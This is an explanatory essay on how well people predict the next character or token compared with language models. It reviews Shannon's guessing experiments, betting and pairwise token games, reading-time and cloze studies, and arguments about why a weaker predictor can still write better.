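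A third figure from this experiment, 1.34 bits per character, appears in Tune's lecture and elsewhere. It comes from averaging the twelve subjects' final winnings. Winnings grow exponentially, so the best subject's total is much larger than the others and almost entirely determines the average. The average is about a twelfth of that total, which raises the estimate by log2 12 = 3.58 bits, or 0.05 bits for each of the 75 characters, from the best subject's 1.29 to 1.34. As an estimate of an average person's loss, 1.34 is about a quarter of a bit too low.

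Seventy-five characters are about 14 words, so the choice of passage matters a lot. Teahan and Cleary ran a compression program on the same passage after training it on Malone's other volumes. The program predicts each character from how often it has followed the preceding few. It averaged 1.73 bits per character on the passage and 1.49 on the book's whole last chapter (46,137 characters). By this measure the passage was harder to predict than the chapter, so the subjects might have scored better on other passages.

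In the 1990s, people were clearly better than machines at predicting text. Kontoyiannis opened a paper by asking what makes humans so much more efficient than machines at estimating entropy. Teahan and Cleary thought the gap was smaller than it looked, because the human experiments used only letters and spaces, while most programs also had to predict punctuation and capitals. With more training text by and about Jefferson, their program reached 1.46 bits per character.

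Language models have since reached lower loss than the human estimates. Ren and colleagues cite a result of 1.08 bits per character for Transformer-XL, a 2019 neural model, on Wikipedia text reduced to the same 27 characters, and suggest that people may not be able to outperform such models. The human estimates came from different texts, however, and the model could look back over several hundred characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) points out that a model returns its full probability distribution, so one can calculate the entropy estimate directly instead of inferring it from guesses, as Shannon did.

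### Weighing two tokens at a time

Letter games are less suited to comparisons with today's models, which predict tokens. There are about 50,000 possible tokens, too many for a player to keep guessing until right or to bet on every one. For their second experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues therefore built a game in which the player read a passage of up to 120 tokens from OpenWebText and saw two candidates for the next token, one real and one generated by GPT-2-small. The player then chose one of 11 probabilities that the first candidate was real: 99%, 90%, 80% and so on down to 10% and 1%.

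Each answer gives a ratio. A player who puts 20% on one candidate and 80% on the other considers the first a quarter as likely as the second. Because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, the real token's probability is 1 divided by the sum of every token's ratio to it, including its own ratio of 1. For example, if the vocabulary has three tokens and the player thinks the other two are 0.5 and 0.25 times as likely as the real one, the ratios add up to 1.75, so the player gives the real token a probability of 1/1.75, or about 0.57.

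Doing this for the full vocabulary would take about 50,000 questions per position. Most tokens are so unlikely that they add almost nothing to the sum, so the team used importance sampling to concentrate on the likely ones. They sampled candidates from GPT-2-small's probabilities and divided each ratio by the probability of drawing that candidate, so that candidates drawn often count less each time they appear.

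Suppose GPT-2-small gives the three tokens above probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The corrected ratios are 1/0.5 = 2, 0.5/0.25 = 2 and 0.25/0.25 = 1. Over many draws from GPT-2-small's probabilities, the ratios average 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75, which is the right sum. A few draws give only an approximation. For example, if the second and third tokens are drawn once each, the average is 1.5, and the first token's estimated probability is 0.67 instead of 0.57.

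To reduce this noise, the team estimated the difference between the player's loss and GPT-2-small's loss, and added GPT-2-small's loss, which it could measure exactly. If a player agreed perfectly with GPT-2-small, every term in the calculation would equal 1 and one question would be enough to determine the player's loss. The more a predictor differs from GPT-2-small, the noisier the estimate of its loss becomes.

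Using GPT-2-small created another problem, because players could exploit their knowledge that a language model had produced the wrong candidate. A player who believed that GPT-2-small's tokens were indistinguishable from real ones would answer 50% every time, which would give no information about their view of the text. The team therefore designed a scoring rule that rewards players for ignoring where the candidates came from. The score was GPT-2-small's probability for the real candidate multiplied by the logarithm of the player's probability for it.

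The multiplication works because it makes GPT-2-small's probabilities cancel out. Call the candidates x and y, and let h be the player's probabilities and g be GPT-2-small's. In the player's view, the chance that x is real and y is generated is proportional to h(x) · g(y). The score in that case is multiplied by g(x), so the product is h(x) · g(x) · g(y). If y is the real one, the product is h(y) · g(x) · g(y). Both products contain g(x) · g(y), so that factor doesn't affect the best answer, which is h(x)/(h(x) + h(y)), the number required for the experiment.

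Under this rule, the score is tiny whenever GPT-2-small considered the real token unlikely, so players had little incentive to think carefully about surprising tokens. This may matter because those tokens contribute most to the loss. Participants also received a fixed $15 for 120 rounds, about half an hour of work.

Fifty-four people took part. Nineteen answered all 40 questions of the first set, and 11 answered all 80 questions of the second. The resulting 1,640 comparisons (19 × 40 + 11 × 80) come from at most 30 people and cover 120 positions in the text, with 19 or 11 answers for each. Three models went through the same procedure on the same positions: GPT-2-small itself, the larger GPT-2-medium, and a two-layer model with 14 million parameters that the team had trained as a minimal example.

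People did worse than all three models, with a higher estimated perplexity. Their perplexity was still higher when the team repeated the calculation 100 times, removing a random half of the players each time, so a few bad players cannot explain the result. It was also higher when the team kept only the 84 positions where the right answer was a whole word, which makes tokenization an unlikely explanation.

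In their first account of the results, Shlegeris and colleagues said their human estimate was inconsistent with Shannon's range, which they converted to a perplexity of 7 to 60 per token, and listed reasons it might be too high. It must therefore have been above 60. People scored worse than the two-layer model, whose perplexity gives a rough check on this. The model's true loss is 1.3 bits higher than GPT-2-small's, which multiplies the perplexity by about 2.5. GPT-Neo-125M, which is about as large as GPT-2-small, has a perplexity of 29 on held-out text from the Pile. The two-layer model's perplexity should then be around 70, though the method would have estimated about 50 if it understated the loss by half a bit.

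### Which way the errors push

The method can understate the loss of anyone who differs from GPT-2-small. The average of the ratios depends on a few very large ones, which occur when GPT-2-small draws a token to which it gives a low probability but which the player finds plausible. Small samples usually miss those draws, so the average is too small and the player's estimated probability for the real token is too high. Shlegeris and colleagues tested this on two models whose true loss they knew. With about 40 comparisons per position, the method understated the loss by up to 0.5 bits. They considered this acceptable because the differences between people and models were much larger. But the experiment with people had only 11 or 19 comparisons per position, so the estimated human loss may be too low by more than 0.5 bits.

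The other known errors mostly push the estimated loss up. The calculation assumes that all players have the same probabilities for a given passage. Suppose one player gives the real token 50% and another gives it 5%. Their losses on it are 1 bit and 4.32 bits, an average of 2.66. The method averages their sums of ratios, 2 and 20, to get 11, which implies a probability of 1/11 and a loss of 3.46 bits. Whenever players disagree about the real token's probability, the estimate is higher than their average loss. It exceeds the loss from averaging their probabilities by even more, since that would give the real token 27.5% and a loss of 1.86 bits.

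Limiting players to 11 answers also raises the estimated loss. The lowest button was 1%, so the smallest ratio a player could express was 1 to 99, but many tokens are far less likely than that. Suppose the real token has a probability of 50% and GPT-2-small draws a candidate to which both it and the player assign a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the player could report this, the corresponding term would be 1. With the 1% button it is about 50. In ten comparisons where every other term is 1, this one answer adds about 2.6 bits to the loss at that position. The effect would get worse with more data. A ratio of at least 1/99 for each of 50,000 tokens adds up to more than 500, so with unlimited comparisons no player could get a loss below about 9 bits.

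The team handled this error by rounding the models' answers to the same 11 buttons and also reporting those results. This makes the comparison fairer, but the human value is still too high. Coarser rounding, down to three possible answers, made the models much worse but barely changed the human result. Apparently the finer steps in people's answers carried little information.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, and bad calibration in either direction raises the estimated loss. A player who clicks 90% when 99% is justified makes the odds of the alternative 11 times as high as they should be. A player who clicks 99% for the wrong token gives the real one a probability of 1% or less. Some players also found the scoring hard to understand and may not have given their real opinions. Shlegeris and colleagues believe that the high human perplexity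 is probably partly due to bad calibration rather than to poor knowledge of language. Fabien Roger, who designed and ran the experiment, repeated the point after seeing the results of the rounding test.

People's bad calibration is part of the loss they get, as it would be for a model, but it distorts an estimate of how much they know about what comes next. Shannon's method removes this effect, because the experimenter derives the probabilities from the subject's record, while betting and pairwise comparison both include it. Practice could probably improve calibration quickly. Cover and King's subjects had five hours for 75 characters, while players of the token game had about 15 seconds per question.

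The remaining problems could bias the comparison in either direction. The sample of 120 positions is small given how much loss varies from token to token, and 80 of the positions came from only eight texts. Some of the passages may have been in the GPT-2 models' training data, which would help the models but not the people. The team couldn't check this because it didn't know what text GPT-2 had trained on, but it noted that the GPT-2 perplexities were close to those of GPT-Neo on held-out text.

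We can't calculate the net effect of these errors, so we know little about the human loss in this experiment except that it was high. We can be more certain that people scored worse than GPT-2-small, because the understatement favored people and the models were limited to the same 11 buttons. But we still can't conclude that people know less about the next token than GPT-2-small does, because players disagreed with each other and were badly calibrated.

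### The estimates in common units

The tokens in the OpenWebText game averaged 4.5 characters, so Shannon's 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character becomes 2.7 to 5.9 bits per token, or a perplexity of about 7 to 60. The table uses the same conversion for all the letter experiments.

| Experiment | What the figure is | Bits per character | Bits per token | Perplexity per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
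| Shannon, lower bound | bound on text entropy, nobody's loss | 0.6 | 2.7 | 7 |
| Shannon, upper bound | one or two people's guesses, probabilities fitted afterward | 1.3 | 5.9 | 60 |
| Jamison and Jamison | same, two people | 1.63–1.67 | 7.3–7.5 | 160–180 |
| Moradi and colleagues | same, eight people, four books | 1.62–3.00 | 7.3–13.5 | 160–12,000 |
| Ren and colleagues, all sessions | same, 683 people | 1.41 | 6.3 | 80 |
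| Ren and colleagues, best sessions | same, extended to unlimited context | 1.22 | 5.5 | 45 |
| Cover and King, individuals | bets of 12 people | 1.29–1.90 | 5.8–8.6 | 55–375 |
| Cover and King, committee | weighted average of the 12 people's bets | 1.25 | 5.6 | 50 |
| Shlegeris and colleagues | pairwise comparisons of tokens | above 1.3 | above 5.9 | above 60 |

The best and worst bettors differ by 0.6 bits per character, which gives the worst nearly seven times the perplexity of the best. An error of 0.1 bits per character, well within the noise of most of these experiments, changes the perplexity by more than a third.

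The conversion also makes people's loss look a little too low, because the letter experiments left out capitals, punctuation and numbers, which a model has to predict. Teahan and Cleary found that their program needed 10% fewer bits per character when a text was reduced to letters and spaces. If the same holds for people, Shannon's upper bound would be about 1.44 bits per character on full text, and the perplexity would be about 90 per token instead of 60.

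By comparison, GPT-Neo-125M's perplexity on the Pile is 29, give or take about 11. A perplexity of 29 equals 4.9 bits per token, or about 1.1 bits per character at the same rate. Given that uncertainty, and because the Pile contains different kinds of text from a biography or a newspaper, a gap of a few tenths of a bit wouldn't settle who predicts better. Still, every figure in the table from people's own predictions is higher than the model's, including the committee's and the one from the best online sessions. The only lower figure is Shannon's 0.6, which no person achieved.

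## Do reading times show how well people predict without asking them?

In all the experiments so far, people reported their expectations by typing guesses, placing bets or choosing percentages, and their bad calibration affected the results. Measuring reading times can avoid this problem, because people slow down at words they don't expect, even when nobody asks them to predict. Psycholinguists, who study how the mind processes language, record how long readers spend on each word and look for the language model whose surprisals best match those times. If readers slow down in proportion to their own surprisal, the best-matching model should predict text about as well as they do, and its loss would estimate theirs.

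The link between surprisal and reading time is well established. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites studies in which model surprisal predicted reading times in eleven languages. In more than 2.2 million measurements from six English datasets, the relationship was linear, so one more bit of surprisal adds about the same reading time to an easy word as to a hard one. There is much weaker support for inferring a human loss from the model that best matches reading times.

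### Better predictors, worse fit

Researchers measure reading times either by tracking people's eyes or by self-paced reading, in which the participant presses a key to reveal each word. They fit a regression, a formula that predicts the time for each word from simple properties such as its length and its position in the sentence. Then they add a model's surprisals to the formula. The usual measure of fit is the increase in log-likelihood, which measures how much more probable the new formula makes the observed times.

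Until about 2021, studies mostly found that models with a lower loss also fit reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite in 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. They used self-paced reading times from the Natural Stories Corpus, in which 181 people read ten stories, and eye-tracking data from the Dundee Corpus, in which ten people read 67 newspaper editorials. On both corpora, the smallest model in each family, with about 125 million parameters, fit best, and the fit got steadily worse with size.

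Oh and Schuler (2023) reconciled the two findings in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*. They used Pythia, a set of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers trained all eight on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order and saved copies during training. For most sizes, the fit to reading times improved until the model had seen about two billion tokens and then declined. At two billion tokens, size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, every larger model fit worse than every smaller one.

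Oh and Schuler also trained eight smaller models, the largest the size of the smallest Pythia. Among these, the fit to reading times improved with size up to a tiny two-layer model, then got worse. When they plotted fit against perplexity, models of different sizes fell on a single curve that rises and then falls. The older studies had apparently tested models on the rising side. The fit to brain imaging data also gets worse with larger models, according to *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025).

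### The loss at the peak

If the peak of this curve marks human performance, readers predict very badly by today's standards. In the three older families, the finished models that fit reading times best have about 125 million parameters. Even a 70-million-parameter model fits best early in its training, so the loss at the peak is higher than that of a finished model about half the size of GPT-2-small. This agrees with the direct tests, in which people also did worse than models of about that size.

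The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure of fit doesn't depend on the loss. Before fitting, Oh and Schuler subtracted the mean from each predictor, including surprisal, and the mean surprisal is the loss. Suppose a model halved the probability of every real token and moved the other half to nonsense tokens that never occur in any text. Every surprisal, and therefore the loss, would rise by exactly 1 bit, and the perplexity would double. The fit to reading times would stay the same, because the differences in surprisal between words would not change.

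Multiplying all the surprisals by a constant makes no difference to the fit either. If one model gives three words 2, 4 and 6 bits and another gives them 4, 8 and 12 bits, the regression assigns the second model half as many milliseconds per bit. Fit therefore shows which model has the most human-like pattern of easy and hard words. Estimating a human loss from it also requires assuming that readers have the same average surprisal as that model, which reading times can't test.

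The position of the peak also depends on choices unrelated to readers. Oh and Schuler report a reviewer's warning that adding word frequency to the regression might move it. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (2026), a study of Chinese, raises the possibility that the relationship depends on genre, in which case the peak would differ between newspaper editorials and short stories. According to *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026), surprisals calculated from a large model's internal layers can fit reading times better than those from its final output. A large model that fits badly may therefore contain a better-fitting predictor, which makes its poor fit weak evidence about a reader's loss.

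### Knowledge, memory or haste

Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen review the evidence in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* and conclude that the fit to reading times declines because current models predict words much better than readers can. They attribute this partly to long-term memory. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. A model can therefore complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", while many readers never knew the answer or have forgotten it. The other cause they give is short-term memory. A model can retrieve a name that appeared thousands of words earlier, whereas readers of a long Russian novel lose track of the characters.

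The pattern of errors supports the first part of this explanation. In the 2022 study, larger models particularly underestimated reading times for names, other nouns and adjectives. The average surprisal of the largest and smallest models typically differed by more than 2 bits on these words, more than on the text as a whole. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, extended the analysis to four corpora and four model families. They divided the words into five groups by frequency, and the fit to reading times declined most steeply with model size in the rarest group.

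Oh and colleagues also found that Pythia models of all sizes gave similar surprisals until about two billion tokens of training, after which the larger ones predicted better, especially on rare words. When the models could see only the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens, surprisal on rare words rose more for large models than for small ones. Large models evidently gain more from distant text. GPT-2-small also gained from distant text when it copied repeated passages that people could not recall.

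However, reading times for names may not reflect prediction alone. Oh and Schuler cite research showing that people take longer to process a name like "Elvis Presley" than a common noun like "a singer", because the name calls up many associations. Some of that extra time may have nothing to do with surprise, so a model that gives "Presley" a low surprisal after "Elvis" could underestimate the reading time even if the word was just as predictable to the reader.

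*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on how little time readers have. On a first pass, people look at an average word for less than 250 milliseconds, and they must start preparing the next eye movement well before they leave it. The brain response associated with activating a word's meaning comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appears. The eyes therefore often move on before the reader has worked the previous word into the meaning of the sentence. Michaelov and Levy conclude that the predictions behind reading times must often rest on something simpler, such as which words usually follow the last one.

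To test this, they calculated n-gram surprisals from six text collections, the largest with trillions of tokens, and compared them with eye movements in the Provo Corpus, in which 84 people read 55 short passages. Word frequency alone and the probability of a word given the previous one correlated best with most measures of reading time. The correlation grew weaker as they took two, three and then four preceding words into account. They then followed the Pythia models through training. In almost all cases, a model's surprisals matched reading times best when they most resembled simple n-gram statistics.

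On this account, the peak is weak evidence of how well people can predict. If we judged prediction from the n-gram results in the same way, readers would appear to use at most one preceding word, but the Belfast experiments showed that people guess better with a full extra sentence of context. Reading times reflect what the brain can work out in a quarter of a second, and the same reader may predict much better with ten seconds to think. The loss at the peak would then overestimate human prediction loss.

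Both explanations may be partly right, since a model that has not yet learned to predict rare words from their context will also look more like an n-gram model. But they differ on whether the decline in fit marks the point where models overtake people. If the models' superior knowledge causes the decline, models past the peak predict words that readers can't, whereas if readers' haste causes it, those models have only overtaken the shallow predictions that guide the eyes.

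### Completions point to a larger model

Sentence completions test the same question without time pressure. *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction*, the 2020 comparison in which models gave people's guesses too little probability, took its human answers from *Limits on lexical prediction during reading* (Luke and Christianson, 2016), which used the Provo Corpus passages. The 470 people who typed guesses for the next word were separate from the 84 readers, and they gave about 40 answers for each of the 2,689 words. Only 5% of content words were highly predictable, and for most words people guessed some other word more often than the one in the text.

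This makes the models' low probabilities less surprising. People's favorite answer is usually wrong, so a model that predicts the text well should give it a moderate probability. The share of people who give that answer also overstates how sure they are. If every participant thinks "tea" has a 60% chance and "coffee" 40%, they will all type "tea", and its cloze probability will be 100%. A model that gives "tea" 60% matches every participant's estimate but appears to underestimate the human answer.

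Luke and Christianson found another reason to be careful with reading times. Their eye-tracked readers were not measurably slower when people had expected a different word, and on several measures they were faster. Readers could often anticipate the meaning or grammatical category of the next word but not the word itself, and this also sped them up. Expecting one city and seeing another therefore apparently still speeds up reading, although the wrong guess does not reduce loss.

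*Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024) used a larger dataset of 3,085 sentences with at least 100 answers each. Pythia-160M ranked people's most common answer first only 28% of the time. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol) tested Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on the same sentences. The best model assigned a probability of only about 25% to words that three in four people gave. But larger models generally matched people's answers better, the reverse of the trend in reading times.

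| Human data | Models compared | Best match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| reading times | finished GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models, 124 million to 66 billion parameters | the smallest in each family, about 125 million |
| reading times | Pythia during training, 70 million to 12 billion parameters | most sizes after about two billion tokens |
| reading times | newly trained models of up to 70 million parameters | a two-layer model |
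| sentence completions | Pythia, 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters | the largest, 2.8 billion |

The models that best match the two kinds of data differ in size by more than a factor of 20. They should be about the same size if the best match revealed how well people predict. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that larger models are better at guessing words that suit the meaning but less sensitive to the low-level statistics that matter for recognizing words. That fits Michaelov and Levy's account of reading. It also means that the most human-like model depends on which human behavior it has to match.

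### When readers go back

Surprisal also leaves out much of what slows readers down. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded 368 people reading garden-path sentences, which mislead readers at first. In "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", most readers assume that the hiker found a dog until they reach "was". The control sentence, "The hiker found that the dog was…", prevents this misreading. The researchers fitted the relationship between surprisal and reading time on ordinary sentences from news and novels, using 409 sets of surprisals from several kinds of models. They then used it to predict the extra reading time on the garden-path sentences.

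The predictions were close when readers kept moving forward but far too small when they went back. On average across three types of garden-path sentence, people who moved forward spent 17 milliseconds longer on the critical word than in the control sentence, and GPT-2's surprisals predicted 12. Looking back from the critical word was 92% more common than in the controls, while the largest predicted increase was 8%. At the following word, readers who went back spent 584 milliseconds more before they got past it, while the largest model prediction was 29. Larger models and models with more training data predicted even smaller effects.

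No plausible surprisal could explain this gap. Timkey and colleagues estimate that each bit adds at most 12.4 milliseconds to this measure. At that rate, 584 milliseconds correspond to 47 bits, which would mean that readers considered the critical word more than a hundred trillion times less likely in the misleading sentence than in the control. The model with the strongest link to reading time gave no word more than 25 bits. The problem remains even if reading time doesn't rise linearly with surprisal. At words that GPT-2 gave 12 to 15 bits, readers who went back took 802 milliseconds in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences, so no single conversion from surprisal to time fits both.

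Timkey and colleagues think the extra time reflects the work of detecting and repairing a mistaken reading of the sentence. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* argues that surprisal from a neural model can explain such effects, so the failure may come from the 409 sets of surprisals rather than from surprisal in general. Either way, anyone who estimates a human loss by turning reading times into bits, using a conversion based on ordinary sentences, will count time spent on repairs as evidence of poor prediction and overestimate the reader's loss.

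### Could a better model of readers give a number?

Reading times show where models have overtaken people better than they measure how well people predict. The steep decline on rare words is good evidence that large models anticipate some words readers don't, because the direct tests, in which people guessed the words, found the same advantage. Without those tests, the decline would show only that models had become less like readers.

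Oh and Linzen propose building models with human-like memory instead of searching among existing ones. They suggest training on about as much text as a person encounters, as teams in the BabyLM Challenge already do with at most 100 million words. They also suggest removing knowledge most readers lack, giving partial credit for words of similar meaning, and making models forget earlier text. The evidence for these remedies is mixed so far. Limiting a model's access to earlier words has improved its fit to ordinary reading in several studies, but the memory-limited models that Timkey and colleagues tested did no better at predicting rereading.

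Oh and Linzen call the current evidence observational and preliminary, since most datasets record people reading ordinary text. They propose experiments that vary memory directly. Researchers could time people reading facts about real people and places and then ask which facts they already knew, or have them read stories that require recalling a list from earlier in the text. These experiments would separate the effect of knowledge from the extra time that names take for other reasons. A model that passed such tests would have the right pattern of easy and hard words for the right reasons, but its loss would estimate the reader's loss only if its probabilities were also right in absolute terms. To check that, researchers would still have to ask people what they expect.

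## How can a worse predictor be a better writer and thinker?

People did worse at the token game than models about the size of GPT-2-small, yet they write far more coherently than GPT-2 did. GPT-2's individual sentences are mostly fluent, but its text loses coherence over a paragraph or more. *Improving Language Generation with Sentence Coherence Objective* (2020) reports that GPT-2's text drifts off topic in long paragraphs and includes a sample with the sentence "Breathing is particularly hard in the high-pitched high pitch, low pitched pitches."

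Attempts to measure the drift give mixed results. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (2023) compared human continuations of story openings from two collections with continuations by GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2. It scored how similar each continuation was in meaning to its opening. On one collection the human continuations scored 0.48 and GPT-2-XL's scored 0.34, but on the other the scores were 0.31 and 0.30. The measure is crude because a story can stay on topic and still contradict itself.

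*Coherence boosting* (2021) reports a more informative test, in which GPT-2 Large continued the first sentence of each of 5,000 articles for up to 200 tokens. Strengthening the influence of distant words on its predictions moved its text closer to the human articles on every measure, including three that the paper introduced for long-range coherence. GPT-2 apparently had more information about the earlier text than it used when writing.

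GPT-2 was also better at recognizing coherent text than at producing it. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (2019) took the first 15 sentences of each story and made 14 copies, each with a different pair of neighboring sentences swapped. A model that has learned something about how events follow one another should give the original a higher probability than the copies. The smallest GPT-2 did this more accurately than an earlier model built for writing stories. But when GPT-2 wrote its own stories, it could get stuck repeating itself. The researchers traced this mainly to the decoding algorithm, the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities. The repetition came from picking only among the few most likely tokens.

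Loss doesn't depend on the decoding algorithm, so the same model can write well or badly depending on how somebody samples from it. This is one reason that, as *Fabula Entropy Indexing* (2021) notes, researchers generally consider perplexity insufficient for judging story generators and ask human readers instead.

### One good continuation or all of them

Shlegeris and colleagues argue that a worse predictor can be a better writer because predicting requires knowing every plausible next token and how likely each one is, while writing requires finding only one that works.

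Someone can write flawless text and still be bad at predicting what other people write. In the earlier example, half of all writers continue an opening with "tea" and half with "coffee". Suppose one writer always continues with "tea" and expects everyone else to do the same, giving "tea" 99% and "coffee" 1%. This writer's surprisal is 6.64 bits when "coffee" comes, and the average loss is 3.33 bits. The model that gave 90% to "tea" had a loss of 1.74 bits, and a perfect predictor has a loss of 1 bit.

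A better predictor can also be a worse writer, as with GPT-2. Suppose a model predicts perfectly except that it always reserves 1% of its probability for tokens that no sensible writer would use at that point. Its loss is only log2(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits per token, above the entropy of the text. That is about a fiftieth of the gap between GPT-Neo-125M and GPT-Neo-1.3B, whose perplexities on held-out text from the Pile are 29 and 18. But the chance that the model writes 200 tokens without picking a bad one is 0.99^200, or 13%, so 87% of its passages of that length contain at least one nonsensical token.

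Writing is also harder for a model than prediction because it has to continue from its own mistakes. In a prediction test, it sees the real text up to each position, so a bad guess at one token doesn't affect the next guess.

*Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, a 2022 forum post, points out that a model trained on prediction must use part of its limited capacity for features that readers don't notice when they judge coherence. A model of the same size trained only to continue text in one reasonable way could use all its capacity for that, so it would write better but predict worse. The post adds that next-token prediction probably teaches a model less per bit of data than other tasks would, but developers use it anyway because the data is cheap.

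### Where the bits go

Much of what a predictor must guess has little to do with what the text is about. The forum post describes next-token prediction as largely guessing sentence structure and word choice. Suppose an author writes "that's" 95% of the time and "that is" otherwise. A reader who hasn't noticed and considers the two equally likely has a loss of 1 bit at each such choice. A predictor that has learned the habit has an average loss of 0.29 bits, which is 0.71 bits lower, without understanding the author's argument any better. A model can lower its loss in similar ways on names, date formats, headings and stock phrases, and having read far more widely than a person helps it do so.

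Suppose 95% of the tokens in a text are surface choices of this kind and only 5% depend on following the reasoning. A model has an average surprisal of 2 bits on the surface tokens and 6 bits on the reasoning tokens, while a person has 3 bits on both. The model's loss is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 6 = 2.2 bits, and the person's is 3 bits. The model has the lower loss even though it typically gives the correct reasoning token a probability of 1 in 64, compared with the person's 1 in 8.

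The model could be much worse at reasoning and still have a lower overall loss. It would lose this advantage only if its surprisal on the reasoning tokens reached 22 bits, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 1 in 4 million.

Nor does an improvement in loss reveal what improved. The table adds two possible successors to the model:

| | Surface tokens (95%) | Reasoning tokens (5%) | Loss |
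| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3.0 bits |
| Model | 2 bits | 6 bits | 2.2 bits |
| Successor with better surface prediction | 1.84 bits | 6 bits | 2.05 bits |
| Successor that reasons as well as the person | 2 bits | 3 bits | 2.05 bits |

The last two have the same loss, and only one of them has learned to reason.

The result also depends on the share of reasoning tokens in the text. If they made up 25% instead of 5%, the person and the original model would both have a loss of 3.0 bits, and above that share the person would have the lower loss. A proof or a detective novel might have a much higher share than a typical web page.

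Real text doesn't divide this neatly, because a token can depend on both style and content, and a model that follows an argument will also predict its wording better. Nobody seems to have measured the shares. The best evidence for a split is that the models' lead in the token game shrank when only whole words counted, but that test didn't isolate reasoning.

LAMBADA, a dataset of passages in which the reader must guess a single word from the broad context, comes closer. Shlegeris and colleagues mention an OpenAI comparison that put perplexity on LAMBADA at about 1 to 2 for people and 3 for GPT-3. People do better in this comparison, as they do on the reasoning tokens in the invented example. But OpenAI cited no source for the human figure, which was probably an educated guess. LAMBADA also includes only passages whose missing word people could guess, which favors people.

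### Predicting an author and being one

Some tokens are hard for everybody except the author to predict. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) asks the reader to imagine predicting the next word of everything on the internet. He argues that the difficulty of this task isn't limited by the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it, because predicting a particular text can take more intelligence than writing one like it.

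The clearest case is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the two primes. Whoever made the list picked the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. The predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. If the primes have six digits, there are 68,906 candidates, so a predictor that can't factor has a surprisal of around 16 bits on the first prime. One that can factor has at most 1 bit, because it only has to guess which prime comes first. Both can then find the second prime by division. If the file listed the primes before the product, it would contain the same information, but predicting the product would take only multiplication.

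Ordinary text has the same property to a lesser degree. Research results are one example. News stories are another, since they report events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Authors also revise. Someone may work for an hour on the lyrics of a rap battle, but the model has to predict each word in one pass through its layers. People in the token game were at the same disadvantage, because they guessed within seconds at words the author may have considered for much longer.

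Even nonsense is harder to predict than to write. In Yudkowsky's example, someone asked to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." The speaker produced "mongo" without effort, but a mind that gave it a probability of 20% after hearing the first three words would need an extraordinary understanding of the speaker. Yudkowsky makes the same point about mistakes. A predictor must anticipate which errors a particular author will make, and if it then plays that author, it will make them too, like an actress playing a character less capable than she is. A strong predictor can therefore write worse than it is able to, because it imitates the writing it expects.

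AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses the same argument against the idea that the smartest human authors set a ceiling for language models. Even Yudkowsky's critics mostly agree on this point, but they object to two stronger claims in his essay.

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* claims that predicting text is harder than being an actual human. Reviewers of the essay object that this compares a perfect score on one task with ordinary performance on another. No model of limited size gets a perfect score. People could also do better at living a human life than they do, so that task isn't capped at human intelligence either. A defender of the essay accepted that the claim holds for practically any task, including chess and calculating digits of pi, which makes it true but much less striking.

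One reviewer objected to the essay's title, arguing that the essay shows only that the training task is prediction, and leaves open whether training produces something that works like a predictor, an imitator or something else. The reviewer also noted that developers now train models in other ways too, so conclusions about a model trained purely on human text apply less and less to real ones.

The remaining argument explains half of the puzzle. A person can be an excellent writer and a poor predictor, because writers don't have to predict their own next word. It doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicted better than people, since GPT-2 couldn't factor large numbers or foresee experimental results either. Its advantage must have come from the easier tokens.

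### Does scoring whole texts change the ranking?

If people can keep a long text coherent and GPT-2 could not, then perhaps it is a mistake to score one token at a time. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster of AI progress, argued this in the comments under the 2022 forum post. Lawrence Chan, one of the study's authors, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued against it.

Barnett proposed a different standard, on which a model reaches human level when a human judge can no longer reliably tell long passages of its text from real ones. (Barnett later built a forecasting method on this idea.) A model that met this standard could replace human writers, which is what people care about. Barnett compared training a model on next-token prediction to training a tennis robot to predict an expert's muscle movements. Most people would say the robot had reached human level when it played as well as a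 person, even if it had long predicted the next movement better than people could.

Chan replied that the study was meant to compare people and models on the measure that models train on, and that "language modeling" means learning the probabilities of text. Some language models, such as Google's BERT, can't really be used to write. Chan added that prediction also mattered because Redwood Research wanted to understand how models work internally, and a model that predicts at about a human level might rely mainly on concepts that people also use. Since even small models predict better than people, they probably contain some concepts that people would find alien.

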